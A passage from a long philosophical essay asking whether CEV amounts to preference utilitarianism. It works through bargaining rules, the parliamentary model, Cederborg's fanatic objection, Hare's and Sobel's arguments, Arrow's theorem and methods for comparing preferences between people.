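So the strength of people's wishes matters most clearly in the rules that Yudkowsky made optional. As far as he describes it, the decision about what replaces the initial dynamic looks closer to majority rule than to utilitarianism.

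CEV can also fail to produce an answer, whereas adding up preferences over a finite list of options always leaves at least one with the highest total, even if it is tied or the margin is small. Yudkowsky wants the AI to be able to find that humanity doesn't want anything coherent. He would let it try extrapolating people further, and then try one other order for the steps. If neither attempt produced agreement, the AI should stop.

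Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to "satisfice", which means finding something good enough rather than looking for the best possible outcome. It would give civilisation emergency first aid and leave the rest of the future to people themselves. A preference utilitarian might recommend the same restraint if people strongly wanted to run their own lives, but would still have to compare it with every alternative.

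Yudkowsky uses the language of addition to explain why wishes might cohere. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes "add up instead of cancelling out". This is a reason to expect agreement, not a rule for what the AI should do when people disagree.

### Juice for two

Telling an AI to ignore whatever people disagree about works for pizza toppings, because people can choose their own. It works less well when everyone wants help and the AI can give only one kind. In his later account, Yudkowsky imagines a helper that can bring only one kind of juice to two people. It should bring one that both of them like. If there isn't one, it should find a juice that one person likes and the other is lukewarm about, and flip a coin "or something" to decide which person gets the juice they like.

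A utilitarian would need the coin only to break a tie. As with the slice of pie, adding utilities always favours the person who cares slightly more, while Yudkowsky's coin gives both people an equal chance.

### A parliament of delegates

For larger conflicts, Yudkowsky refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", which was designed for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the idea in *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (2021). In CEV, the delegates represent people instead of theories. Each delegate has limited influence and can give way on issues its person hardly cares about in return for support on the issues that person cares about most.

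Yudkowsky says that a vegan shouldn't need to seize control of CEV to protect animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group with strong objections should be able to prevent it. For example, suppose ten people each have 100 tokens to spend across ten issues. Nine of them care equally about every issue, so each spends 10 tokens on keeping the right to hurt animals, for a total of 90. The tenth, a vegan, spends all 100 of hers on stopping them. She wins that issue but has no say on the other nine.

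Adding utilities would often protect the animals too. But the vegan's tokens measure how much she cares about animals compared with her other concerns, not compared with how much the other nine people care. If all her preferences became twice as strong, adding utilities would give her twice as much influence, but she would still have 100 tokens.

Yudkowsky suggested an auction much like this in the comments on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*. Everyone would have the same amount of money, which would rule out "utility monsters", beings whose preferences are so strong that adding up utilities would give them everything. People could pay to prevent an outcome as well as to bring one about. A utilitarian could imitate the auction fairly closely by rescaling everyone's utilities to the same size before adding them. Whether that is still preference utilitarianism depends on whether equal budgets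 are the right way to compare different people's preferences.

The parliament doesn't protect a minority from a majority that wants something badly enough. Yudkowsky considers a future in which nine people in ten, even after extrapolation, would enjoy being masters of artificial people whom they could hurt as they pleased. He accepts that, under this model, their delegates could override a strongly opposed minority if the majority enjoyed it enough.

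The parliament is also incomplete as a rule for an AI, because somebody has to define what the delegates can trade and what happens if they fail to agree. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) uses bargaining theory, the part of game theory that deals with how people divide the gains from an agreement. The theory's best-known rule shows how much bargaining can differ from addition.

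### Three options and three winners

Suppose an AI must choose one of three options for Alice, Bob and Carol, and can't hold a lottery between them. The numbers are gains over the status quo, on a common scale that everyone accepts.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Carol | Sum | Product | Sum with losses × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 9 |
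| Z | 10 | 10 | −5 | 15 | Carol refuses | 0 |

A preference utilitarian chooses Z, which has the highest sum.

The mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying the gains instead. He measured them from the disagreement point, the outcome if the parties fail to agree, which here is the status quo. Carol refuses Z because it would leave her worse off than no agreement. Of the two remaining options, Y has the higher product.

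The last column is a crude version of Yudkowsky's rule that a no should count for more than a yes. He gave no number, so the factor of four is only an illustration. With that factor, Z is worth 20 − 20 = 0, and X comes first. Any factor above 1.6 puts X ahead of Z.

An AI that acted only on agreement couldn't always decide what to do. Alice, Bob and Carol all prefer both X and Y to the status quo, but Alice prefers X to Y, while Bob and Carol prefer Y to X. If the AI did nothing because of this disagreement, it would go against their shared preference for either option over the status quo.

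Nash's rule doesn't need the common scale. If Carol's numbers were ten times as large, the products for X and Y would both be ten times as large, and Y would still win. But the sums would become 21 for X, 36 for Y and −30 for Z, so the utilitarian would switch from Z to Y.

The rule against lotteries makes a difference here. A gamble that yields Z one time in ten and Y otherwise would give Alice and Bob an average of 3.7 each and Carol an average of 2.2. The product of the three averages is about 30, so Nash's rule would rank the gamble above Y.

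### Finding weights afterwards

Harsanyi's theorem seems to imply that bargainers who choose Y must be maximising some weighted sum. Weights that fit their choice are easy to find. Give Alice a weight of 0.1, Bob 0.3 and Carol 0.6:

- X scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.9
- Y scores 0.1 × 3 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 3
- Z scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1

Y now comes first but, as with the delegates who halved the cake, nobody used these weights to choose it. The bargainers chose it by multiplying their three gains, which treated everyone alike. The weights make Carol look six times as important as Alice, though none of the bargainers believed she was. In *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, Diffractor connects Harsanyi's theorem to a general result about the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. If lotteries are allowed, every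 outcome on the frontier maximises some weighted sum.

Without lotteries, there may be no weights that make a weighted sum select the same option as Nash's rule. For example, we could add two more options, one that gives Bob 10 and the others 1 each, and one that gives Carol 10 and the others 1 each. Each has a product of 10, so Nash's rule still selects Y. But drawing lots between X and the two new options would give each person 4 on average, so no weighted sum puts Y first, as with option C in the coin-toss example.

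*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* contains a real example of the same kind of redescription. Yudkowsky imagines trading with an AI that wants only paperclips. He says he would reject a deal that gave it a star's worth of paperclips for every small happy being he gained, even if he came out ahead, because he would find the split unfair. Another commenter replied that this is compatible with maximising a sum in which the paperclip maker has a tiny weight, or none. That is true, but Yudkowsky was objecting to how the two sides divide the gains, and he had suggested comparing the amounts of matter affected on each side. Knowing this would help more in predicting which other deals he would reject than knowing the weight that fits this one.

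A person who follows a weighted sum accepts it as a guide before choosing. *A fungibility theorem*, which restates a result by Stuart Armstrong, argues that people should treat their own competing values this way. This is a recommendation about how to choose, so following it requires more than the existence of weights that fit the person's choices.

### When bargaining and adding agree

Nash's rule and the utilitarian sum lead to the same option if Alice, Bob and Carol all have plenty of some resource, such as money, and each extra unit is worth the same to all of them. They can then choose Z and have Alice and Bob each pay Carol 5, which leaves all three with 5. The product is 125, compared with 27 for Y. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes the general result that, with a resource like this, following Nash's rule means maximising the total surplus and splitting it equally.

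If an AI's extrapolated people could compensate one another so easily, the procedure claim would be nearly true, because the AI would choose whatever produced the largest total and then divide it up. A superintelligence might have huge resources to hand out, which would make compensation easier. But it is hard to compensate people for giving up their wishes about how the whole world should be, and a second galaxy may be worth much less to somebody than the first. Some people would also refuse any compensation for letting others suffer.

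Even with payments, bargaining depends on something that a utilitarian ignores. Go back to the three options without payments, and suppose that Alice could get 2.5 on her own if the talks broke down, while Bob and Carol would get nothing. Her gain from X is now 7.5 and her gain from Y only 0.5. The products are

X: 7.5 × 1 × 1 = 7.5

Y: 0.5 × 3 × 3 = 4.5

so the bargainers move from Y to X. Nobody's preferences between the options have changed. Alice does better because she has less to lose from a failure to agree, and the choice of disagreement point can have far worse effects than this.

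### Cederborg's objection

Bostrom's delegates must bargain as though a lottery would settle the vote, so that an option with 30 per cent of the votes would have a 30 per cent chance of winning. In fact the option with the most votes wins, but if the delegates acted on that knowledge, a bloc with just over half the votes would have no reason to bargain with anyone. Newberry and Ord also base their preferred version on voting by proportional chances.

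If the delegates can't agree on anything, each votes for its own person's favourite outcome. The delegates assume that every person then has an equal chance of becoming dictator, and this is the disagreement point. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg argues that this disagreement point gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants to hurt other people.

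Take a population in which 1 per cent of people would create hell for everybody else if they could. Hell is worth −100 to each of the others, and any ordinary dictator would give them +1. An ordinary person's expected value from the lottery is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An outcome worth 0 is better than that, so the ordinary delegates would accept a future in which the fanatics take every resource, as long as they don't create hell. The fanatics' delegates don't have to bluff, because the fanatics really do want hell and representing them faithfully is enough.

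Cederborg's own version is worse, because his fanatics want to see the others punished and will accept a lesser punishment if it is certain. If the AI can devise a hell worth −1,000,000, the lottery is worth about −9,999 to an ordinary person. A future worth −5,000 is better, so the ordinary delegates would vote for it, and they would concede even more if the fanatics' ideal were more terrible.

Extrapolation might change the minds of most fanatics, since many of them are probably wrong about some matter of fact. But it would have to change nearly all of them. If hell is more than about a million times as bad as an ordinary outcome is good, one remaining fanatic in a million is enough to make the lottery worse than nothing.

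In a note he added to his account in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this flaw was more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the starting point for negotiation. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. According to Cederborg, nobody had noticed the flaw for over a decade.

Simple addition does much better in this example. In a population of 100 with one fanatic, moving from an ordinary outcome to hell lowers the utility of each of the other 99 people by 101, or 9,999 in total, so the fanatic's preference for hell would have to be stronger than that to outweigh theirs. Yudkowsky's 2004 rules would probably have prevented hell too, because almost everyone would strongly oppose it and the AI needs less agreement to block something than to do it. The objection therefore applies only to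 the parliament's disagreement point, and a preference utilitarian can fully agree with it.

Cederborg argues that the problem extends to any AI that does what a group wants, because a single person among billions has no real influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. To protect individuals, he would give each person a say over those preferences. He also warns against simply dropping the pretend lottery, because any majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

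A designer could keep the bargaining and use the status quo as the disagreement point, as in the example with Alice, Bob and Carol. If the talks failed, the AI would do nothing, so the fanatics could not threaten anyone with hell. But people who are comfortable as things are could then hold out for a large share of the benefits, while those who urgently need the AI's help would have to accept whatever they were offered.

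## Would people who knew more and thought longer become preference utilitarians?

The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought that anybody who reasoned about morality with enough knowledge and clarity would arrive at preference utilitarianism. Extrapolation would give people that knowledge and clarity. So if Hare was right, the endorsement claim holds for everyone who still makes moral judgments after extrapolation.

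### Hare's argument

Suppose Alice wants to practise the trumpet at midnight, with a strength of 3. Bob, on the other side of a thin wall, wants to sleep, with a strength of 5. Alice asks herself whether it's all right to play. Hare's argument, which he developed most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981), would go like this:

1. Moral judgments are universal. If Alice says that it's all right for her to play, she must say the same about anyone in an exactly similar situation. That includes an imaginary case in which she is the one trying to sleep, with Bob's tiredness and Bob's wishes, and someone else has the trumpet.
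2. Moral judgments guide action. Alice can't sincerely accept one unless she is willing for people to act on it in the imaginary case too.
3. To find out whether she is willing, she must know what Bob's situation is like for him. Hare held that she can't fully know this without coming to want, as strongly as Bob does, to be left in peace if she were in his place.
4. Alice now has two wishes of her own, one of strength 3 for playing and one of strength 5 against. She resolves the conflict as she would resolve any conflict between her own wishes, and the stronger one wins. If more neighbours were trying to sleep, she would acquire their wishes as well, and the larger total would win.

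Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, Hare's argument is about what a person must come to think, which makes it the best case for the endorsement claim.

The third step is the easiest to doubt. *Moral Thinking* presents it as part of what it means to know another person's experience, but *Preference Utilitarianism and Universalizability Thesis* (1996), which otherwise calls the argument forceful, finds that Hare doesn't support this premise well enough. A doctor who loves her work can imagine joining a religious sect and desperately wanting to give up medicine. She may understand that wish perfectly and still hope, now, that her friends would talk her out of it. Her understanding hasn't given her an equally strong wish to get what she would want in the sect.

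There is also a gap before the fourth step. Alice's wish to play is about tonight, and her wish for peace is about a case in which she is Bob, which will never happen. She can have both without conflict, just as she can want sunshine for her picnic and want rain if she were a farmer. Rabinowicz (2010) describes moral thinking, as Hare conceives it, as a thought experiment in which the thinker's own preferences change. For the argument to work, Alice's preferences have to change so much that she treats the two cases as one. Universality requires her to choose one rule for both cases, but it doesn't require her to choose by adding the strengths of the preferences. She might choose the rule under which the person who does worst loses least.

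Somebody who thinks that promises bind absolutely can also pass Hare's test, if she sincerely wants people to keep their promises even when she would suffer for it. Hare treated such a conviction as one more preference, weighted only by its strength. But she thinks promises bind whether or not she wants them to, so she has little reason to accept that treatment unless she is already a utilitarian.

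### Singer's change of mind

Peter Singer was a student of Hare's, according to *Richard Hare*, a profile on the website utilitarianism.net. He became probably the best-known preference utilitarian, but Hare's argument did not satisfy him. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll on Preposterous Universe, Singer said that Hare made impartiality part of the grammar of moral language, which "wasn't really enough for me". A selfish person could presumably avoid the demand for impartiality by giving up moral language. After struggling with this for some years, Singer came to agree with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick that reason itself lets people take a broader point of view than their own.

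Singer later gave up preference utilitarianism too. After holding the view for most of his career, he announced in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), written with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, that he had become a hedonistic utilitarian (Munk Debates, *Peter Singer*). *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek, 2016) defended the new position against four philosophers, including Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp. One dispute was over whether evolution explains away our belief in egoism more easily than our belief in universal benevolence.

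Singer knew the arguments for preference utilitarianism about as well as anyone, and more reflection led him away from it, though one philosopher's change of mind proves little about what eight billion people would conclude. He remained a utilitarian but came to think we should maximise happiness rather than the satisfaction of preferences. If everyone followed him, the endorsement claim would be false, and even an AI that added up their preferences would find that they all wanted it to maximise happiness instead.

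### Is there a fully informed Fred?

The endorsement claim assumes there is a definite answer to what Fred would think if he knew everything relevant. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel raised four objections to theories that define what is good for a person as what a fully informed version of that person would advise. Connie Rosati, another critic of these theories, called them "Ideal Advisor" theories. A LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author applies Sobel's objections to CEV.

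Sobel's first objection is that there are too many advisers. A fully informed Fred at 30 may disagree with a fully informed Fred at 60, including about preference utilitarianism. Listening to only one would be arbitrary. To combine their views, the AI would have to weigh one Fred's preferences against the other's, much as it would weigh the preferences of two different people.

The next two objections are about experience. Perhaps nobody can judge a life of religious devotion without living it, and nobody who has lived it can then judge an atheist's life without bias. Sobel considers having Fred live every relevant life in turn, forget each one before the next, and recover all his memories at the end. But remembering devotion after living a hundred other lives may be very different from being devout, so Fred might still misjudge it. He might also go mad. Hare has the same problem, because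 Alice is supposed to know what everyone else's situation is like for them.

Sobel's last objection is that an idealised Fred might see the actual Fred as we would see ourselves after a terrible brain injury, and conclude that the actual Fred would be better off dead.

As crazy88 points out, CEV has to meet a lower standard than the theories Sobel criticised. Those theories define what is good for Fred, so they have to be right in every case, while CEV only needs an estimate that is good enough to build on. The AI could simulate many versions of Fred, starting at different ages and developing along different paths, and have them vote and trade in a parliament. No single Fred would need amnesia, and the AI would have a way to settle disagreements. The fourth objection would remain, and if most of the possible lives drove Fred insane, most of a random selection of delegates might be insane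 too.

The parliament is a reasonable way to decide what to do for Fred, but it's much less useful for finding out whether he would accept preference utilitarianism. Suppose a minority of the simulated Freds accept it passionately and the rest mildly reject it. The answer then depends on whether the AI counts votes or adds up the strength of their views, and the designers chose the method before any of the Freds began deliberating.

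### The order of arguments

Two Freds who hear the same arguments in a different order may end up with different views. Suppose one first hears about a man who breaks a promise to save five lives. He approves, and starts to think that morality is about totals. He then hears about a surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five others. He is uneasy but accepts it to be consistent, which puts him on his way to becoming a utilitarian. The other Fred hears about the surgeon first and is horrified. When he then hears about the broken promise, he approves of it as a special case and does not move toward utilitarianism.

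Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders, and a lifetime of reflection involves far more than ten. Tomasik makes a related point in his 2013 critique, *CEV*. He thinks human values include "a thousand random shards of intuition" left by accidents of evolution and upbringing, so the result could change drastically depending on which ones the AI happened to make more salient. Yudkowsky himself wrote that different possible futures of the same person would probably write different AIs.

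Supporters of CEV can reply that an extrapolated Fred would know about this effect. Most people don't want their deepest values to depend on which story they heard first, so he would probably reconsider. That should help when the effect of one order depends on a mistake in his reasoning. But Fred also needs a method for reconsidering. He could accept the conclusion that most of the orders lead to, or trust whichever intuition is hardest to shake. Freds who started with different stories may prefer different methods.

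Yudkowsky doesn't think CEV needs a single endpoint. If several were consistent and each was best by its own standard, he would accept any of them, as long as it gave people a good world to live in. Where humanity's course isn't yet predictable, he wants the AI to leave options open and wait. This is a good defence of CEV as a plan, but it doesn't support the endorsement claim, which is true only if people would arrive at one particular theory.

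### Why people might not converge

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss at length whether people would come to agree about what makes the future good. They doubt that most people with power would find the right answer and care enough to act on it, even in reasonably good conditions where everyone has superintelligent advisers.

They accept that people today agree about a lot, and that many moral disagreements come from factual ones. But much of the agreement is about things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist and a preference utilitarian both want to cure malaria, but with nearly unlimited power, the hedonist might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people hardly have preferences, and the preference utilitarian might see little value in that.

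People have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk 10 metres must still be close together, but if their directions differ by five degrees, they will be almost nine miles apart after 100 miles. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has similarly pointed out that human values may look alike now but still differ enough to diverge when people develop them to extremes.

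If there are moral truths, informed people are more likely to agree on them, but the truths may seem alien, and people may not care about them or may prefer not to learn them. If there aren't any, people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have no obvious reason to reach the same view. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such open choices "free parameters".

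Preference utilitarianism avoids some of these choices, because it lets each person decide which experiences are worth having. But it requires others, such as how far to idealise preferences and how to compare their strength, so two preference utilitarians could still want different AIs. However, the agreement MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss requires people to share nearly the same idea of the best possible future, while the endorsement claim requires them to agree only on a general theory. Their argument still makes the endorsement claim less likely, but it counts less strongly against it.

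The history of moral progress gives some hope that people would come to agree on values. According to the World Values Survey, which Forethought cites, industrialising societies tend to move from traditional to secular values, and later towards self-expression. This trend might show that people become wiser as they learn more. It might also be an accident of which countries industrialised first and won the major wars, or an effect of economic conditions that advanced AI would end. Some agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church said he had received a revelation that its members should give up polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

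### What people think now

Moral philosophers have spent more time on these questions than almost anyone, and they still disagree. Some judge acts by their consequences, as utilitarians do. Others believe in duties that hold whatever the consequences, and others start from the virtues of a good person. The public isn't consistently utilitarian. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but many of them wouldn't push a man in front of it to save the five.

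This is some evidence against the endorsement claim, but it's weak. A philosopher's career is much shorter than the reflection that CEV would simulate, and philosophers choose their subject and influence one another. The trolley cases also don't test preference utilitarianism very directly, because they involve a choice about how many people die and leave out everyone's other preferences. Somebody who believes in strict rights might divert the trolley too.

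It's also hard to tell from surveys what reflection does to people. In the comments on Tomasik's critique, one reader cites the 2012 LessWrong survey as evidence that thinking more makes people care more about animals. Another says that the 12.4 per cent of respondents who were vegetarian is about what one would expect at an elite university. Another explanation mentioned there is that the respondents were richer than average. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people as they reflected, and nobody can do that for anything like the amount of reflection in CEV.

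### Would each person defer to everyone else?

People might not have to agree about what is good if each of them would let everyone decide together. Some supporters of CEV expect this, because they think a person who cares about others would want an AI built only from her own wishes to consult everyone else's too. Extrapolating one person would then lead to the same result as extrapolating all of humanity. She would give up little, because a superintelligence could satisfy her selfish wishes with a tiny part of the universe and leave the rest for others.

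MacAskill and Moorhouse take the point about abundance seriously. As people get richer, another luxury matters less to them, while helping another person matters about as much as before. But some selfish desires don't fade with wealth. Somebody might want ever more copies of himself, more shrines to his own image, or a bigger art installation than his rival's. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5 per cent return, that would earn $800 billion a year, and billionaires give away about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that income. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this as only weak evidence about a much richer future, and it's even weaker evidence about what billionaires would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

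Another commenter on Tomasik's critique would prefer an AI that followed only his or her own extrapolated values, and cares less than Yudkowsky does about not being a jerk. More reflection might change the commenter's mind. But even if everybody wanted to consult everybody else, they wouldn't have to be preference utilitarians, because they could want a parliament, equal rights or a separate region of space for each group.

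### Tomasik's critique

Even if extrapolated people don't become preference utilitarians, a preference utilitarian could hope that they would choose a world she approves of. Tomasik did not expect to approve of their choice. He worried about the suffering of wild animals, and about future technology that might create far more suffering, in simulations or in universes made in a laboratory. Some people want to spread life through space however much it suffers, and others want to keep nature free from human interference. Some would make new universes because it would be cool, and some believe that sinners should burn forever.

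Tomasik hoped that better information would change some of these views, but he didn't think it would change all of them. His example is abortion, which some non-religious people still think is wrong after long thought, while others who have thought just as hard disagree. He concluded that some human intuitions are irreconcilable, and he didn't want the AI to include the ones that conflicted with his own. He thought CEV might even be worse than an AI that turned everything into paperclips, because a future full of paperclips might contain less suffering. He advised people who shared his values to promote them directly instead of promoting CEV.

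One commenter replied that people who want others to suffer eternal torture don't want it nearly as much as the victims want to avoid it. This is a good reply if the AI compares the strength of people's wishes, so it relies on something like the procedure claim. It's less reassuring about wild animals, unless the AI counts the animals' preferences or enough people care about them. Another commenter thought Tomasik's most unusual value was how much more he cared about suffering than about happiness, rather than his concern for animals.

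Tomasik at first doubted that his own support for CEV would lead anyone else to cooperate. When he later warmed to CEV, he wrote that cooperation means not getting everything you want in order to avoid getting nothing. So he changed his mind about the value of compromise, but he didn't say that he now expected extrapolated people to share his values.

### Adding up objections to adding up

Suppose Tomasik is right that people will go on disagreeing, and that most of them don't want to live under an AI that maximises the sum of preferences. Such an AI has to count that preference along with the others. Take 100 people and two possible rules. Under the first, the AI goes on maximising the sum forever. Under the second, it gives everyone certain rights and never overrides them, whatever the totals. Leaving aside what people think of the rules themselves, the first rule is worth 10 to each person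 and the second is worth 8. But 70 people object to living under the first rule, with a strength of 4, and the other 30 like it, with a strength of 1. The totals are

First rule: 100 × 10 − 70 × 4 + 30 × 1 = 750

Second rule: 100 × 8 = 800

so the AI maximises the sum by giving up maximising the sum.

This isn't a contradiction, because preference utilitarianism defines which outcome is best but doesn't require anyone to calculate totals to reach it. The AI can't do better by pretending to follow the second rule while following the first, because the 70 people don't want to live under the first rule, and the AI would frustrate that wish even if they never found out. So the AI has to change its own code so that it respects the rights even when overriding them would increase the total.

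The result depends on the numbers. If the 70 people objected with a strength of only 2, the first rule would score

1,000 − 140 + 30 = 890

and the AI would keep it against the wishes of 70 people in 100. Their objection has to be stronger than about 3.3 to make a difference. Under the kind of majority decision that Yudkowsky describes, they could replace the first rule in either case. The result also depends on whether preferences about the rules should count at all. If the AI left them out, the totals would be 1,000 and 800, and it would keep the first rule.

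Some people might object to an AI choosing their rules by adding up preferences, even if it chose the rules they wanted. By the time the AI counts that objection, it is already using the procedure they object to and can no longer fix the problem. Only the designers could have avoided it, by starting with a different procedure.

Too much agreement with preference utilitarianism would cause a different problem. Suppose Alice and Bob become so devoted to satisfying other people's preferences that each wants only for the other to be satisfied. Their levels of satisfaction must then be equal, but both could be 0, 10 or any other number, so their preferences give the AI no reason to choose one outcome over another. The AI can help them only if at least one of them still wants something else, such as Alice wanting to play the trumpet or Bob wanting to sleep.

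## How can one person's preference be weighed against another's?

An AI that adds up preferences has to know how strong Alice's are compared with Bob's. Their choices between gambles don't provide a common unit, which is also why Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open. In an example from the blog post *Why I am not a utilitarian* (2011), Bob gets 5 units of utility from an ice cream and Alice gets 12 from watching a sunset. The post calls the total of 17 "mathematical nonsense" because Bob's units aren't the same as Alice's.

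Still, people make these comparisons all the time. Tomasik imagines an unfeeling billionaire who walks past a homeless girl in the cold. Buying her a coat would leave him slightly worse off by his own standards, so it isn't a Pareto improvement, but most of us think she needs the coat more than he needs the money. Tomasik regards this as a value judgment and accepts that it isn't objective.

### Arrow's theorem

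An AI could try to avoid comparing strengths by using only people's rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this can't work well. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking without gaps or circles and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
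- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group always follows.

Majority voting fails because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose four people rank three options C, B, A from best to worst, three rank them A, C, B, and three rank them B, A, C. Seven of the ten prefer C to B, seven prefer B to A, and six prefer A to C.

Rankings, like ordinary votes, leave out how much people care. If utilities are on a common scale, ranking options by total utility meets Arrow's first and third conditions. It also meets a natural version of the second, because the group's ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities from those two.

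The common scale is essential here, because Amartya Sen later showed that Arrow's result still holds if the AI knows everyone's utilities but can't compare them between people. Without such comparisons, multiplying all of Alice's utilities by a hundred mustn't change the decision, so when the AI ranks two options, it can use only which one she rates higher. Nash's bargaining rule avoids this by measuring gains from the disagreement point, but that breaks Arrow's second condition, because the ranking of two options then depends on a third outcome. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't refute preference utilitarianism or CEV, but anyone who replies to it by adding utilities has to explain where the common scale comes from.

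### Changing places

Harsanyi thought we compare other people's preferences by imagining ourselves in their position, with their tastes as well as their circumstances. Take Alice's wish to play the trumpet, with its strength of 3, and Bob's wish to sleep, with its strength of 5. Carol imagines that tonight she will be one of them. At even odds she should want quiet. If the chance of being Alice rises to five in eight, she should be indifferent, because

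5/8 × 3 = 3/8 × 5

Carol's choices between such gambles would show how she compares Alice with Bob, just as Fred's choices showed how he compared the ring with the diamond.

Harsanyi expected well-informed people to agree about these comparisons, because he thought human beings are basically alike once we allow for differences in biology, upbringing and circumstances. But Dave might know as much about Alice and Bob as Carol does and be indifferent at even odds. Perhaps he would rather be a tired person in a house with music than a rested one in a house without it. In that case his choices reflect his own view of a good life as well as the strength of Alice's and Bob's wishes. Extrapolation could correct Carol's and Dave's factual mistakes, but if they still disagreed, the AI would also need a way to weigh Carol's comparison against Dave's.

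### The same range for everyone

Another approach is to rescale people's utilities by a fixed rule. The simplest gives everyone's worst option a 0 and their best option a 1. Suppose Alice and Bob have four options:

| Option | Alice | Bob | Sum with equal ranges | Sum with equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.35 |
| Q | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 | 2.12 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
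| S | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Alice's and Bob's utility scales both already run from 0 to 1, so the AI picks Q when their ranges are set equal. Q is tied with R as Bob's favourite and is slightly better than nothing for Alice.

This scale ignores everything between the best and the worst. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, gives an example about moral theories, which raise the same mathematical problem. Sophie is 99 per cent sure of a form of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1 per cent to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family by lying. The absolutist theory has only two levels, so lying takes her from the top of its range to the bottom, while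 the deaths of a few people use up a tiny part of the utilitarian range. If the two ranges are treated as equal, Sophie shouldn't lie, even if she gives the absolutist theory a probability of only 0.000001 per cent.

If we replace theories with people, one person who sorts every outcome into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" could outweigh almost a hundred million others whose preferences come in many degrees.

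### The same variance for everyone

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise variance, a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is, by dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance). Alice's standard deviation over the four options is about 0.43 and Bob's is 0.5, so her utility of 1 becomes 2.35 and his becomes 2. The AI now picks P, which scores 2.35, over Q, which scores 2.12 (2 from Bob and 0.12 from Alice).

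Two arguments support scaling everyone's utilities to have equal variance. The first is that someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the total, so a person's influence can be measured by how far their utilities are from complete indifference. If each option is an axis on a graph and distance is measured in a straight line, equal influence requires equal variance. For the second argument, suppose one person's utilities are given a tiny amount of extra weight before anyone else's preferences are known. Each person would expect the same gain from receiving this extra weight if, and only if, everyone's utilities have equal variance.

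But other definitions of distance lead to other scales. If distance means the largest difference on any single axis, the first argument supports equal ranges instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously correct. They favor equal variance partly because it is the only scale that both arguments support.

The last two columns of the table describe the same Alice and Bob and differ only in how their preferences are scaled. Scaling to equal ranges gives both people the same distance between their best and worst options. Scaling to equal variances gives more weight to Alice's favourite, because she likes only one option much while Bob would be equally happy with two. Both methods treat the two people equally, but each makes a different person better off, so choosing a scale is a moral choice.

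The result also depends on which options are on the list. If S, which is worth nothing to either person, is removed, then with equal variances P scores 2.17 and Q scores 2.23, so the AI switches from P to Q. Rescaling for each decision can even produce circular preferences. When there are only two options, both scales give every person the same influence, which amounts to a majority vote, so the ten voters from the section on Arrow's theorem would again produce a cycle.

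For this reason, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would set each person's scale once, using all the decisions that might ever come up. This avoids the circles and also lets some decisions matter more to one person than to another. But somebody has to choose how likely each possible decision is, and for an AI that could bring about almost any future, that choice helps determine how much influence everyone has. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator on this research, concludes that "in a certain sense" the search for a principled scale failed. It also notes that no rescaling method that respects the Pareto condition and has no dictator can be independent of irrelevant options or immune to lying. Lying may matter less for CEV, since the AI would work out people's wishes for itself, but the problem of irrelevant options remains.

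A more basic complaint is that some people may really care more than others. An equal-variance scale can't represent this, because it gives the calmest and the most passionate person the same spread. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether the scale describes how strong preferences really are or only ensures fairness. They mention the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If that's right, the fairness argument works better for people than for the moral theories it mainly concerns. But if fairness is the only justification for the scale, the AI maximises a total that its designers adjusted for fairness, and a preference utilitarian who thinks strength is a real quantity has no reason to want that.

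### Looking in the brain

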